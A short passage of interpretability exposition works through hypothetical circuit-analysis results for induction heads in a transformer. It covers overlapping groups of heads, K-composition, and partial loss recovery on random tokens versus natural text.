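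Suppose heads P1 and I1 alone recover 70 per cent of the loss reduction from induction, and P2, I2 and I3 recover 60 per cent without them. The two figures add up to more than 100 per cent, so the groups partly duplicate each other. If patching also shows that both groups rely on K-composition, the evidence supports the claim that the model runs the textbook algorithm through at least two routes, but not that one pair of heads explains the behaviour.

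The model might also pass every test on random tokens but recover only 60 per cent of the loss reduction on text. The textbook circuit would then describe well how the model continues random repetitions. To explain the remaining 40 per cent on text, the researchers would have to try adding longer matches, parroting and other first-layer inputs to the circuit, and test each addition in turn.
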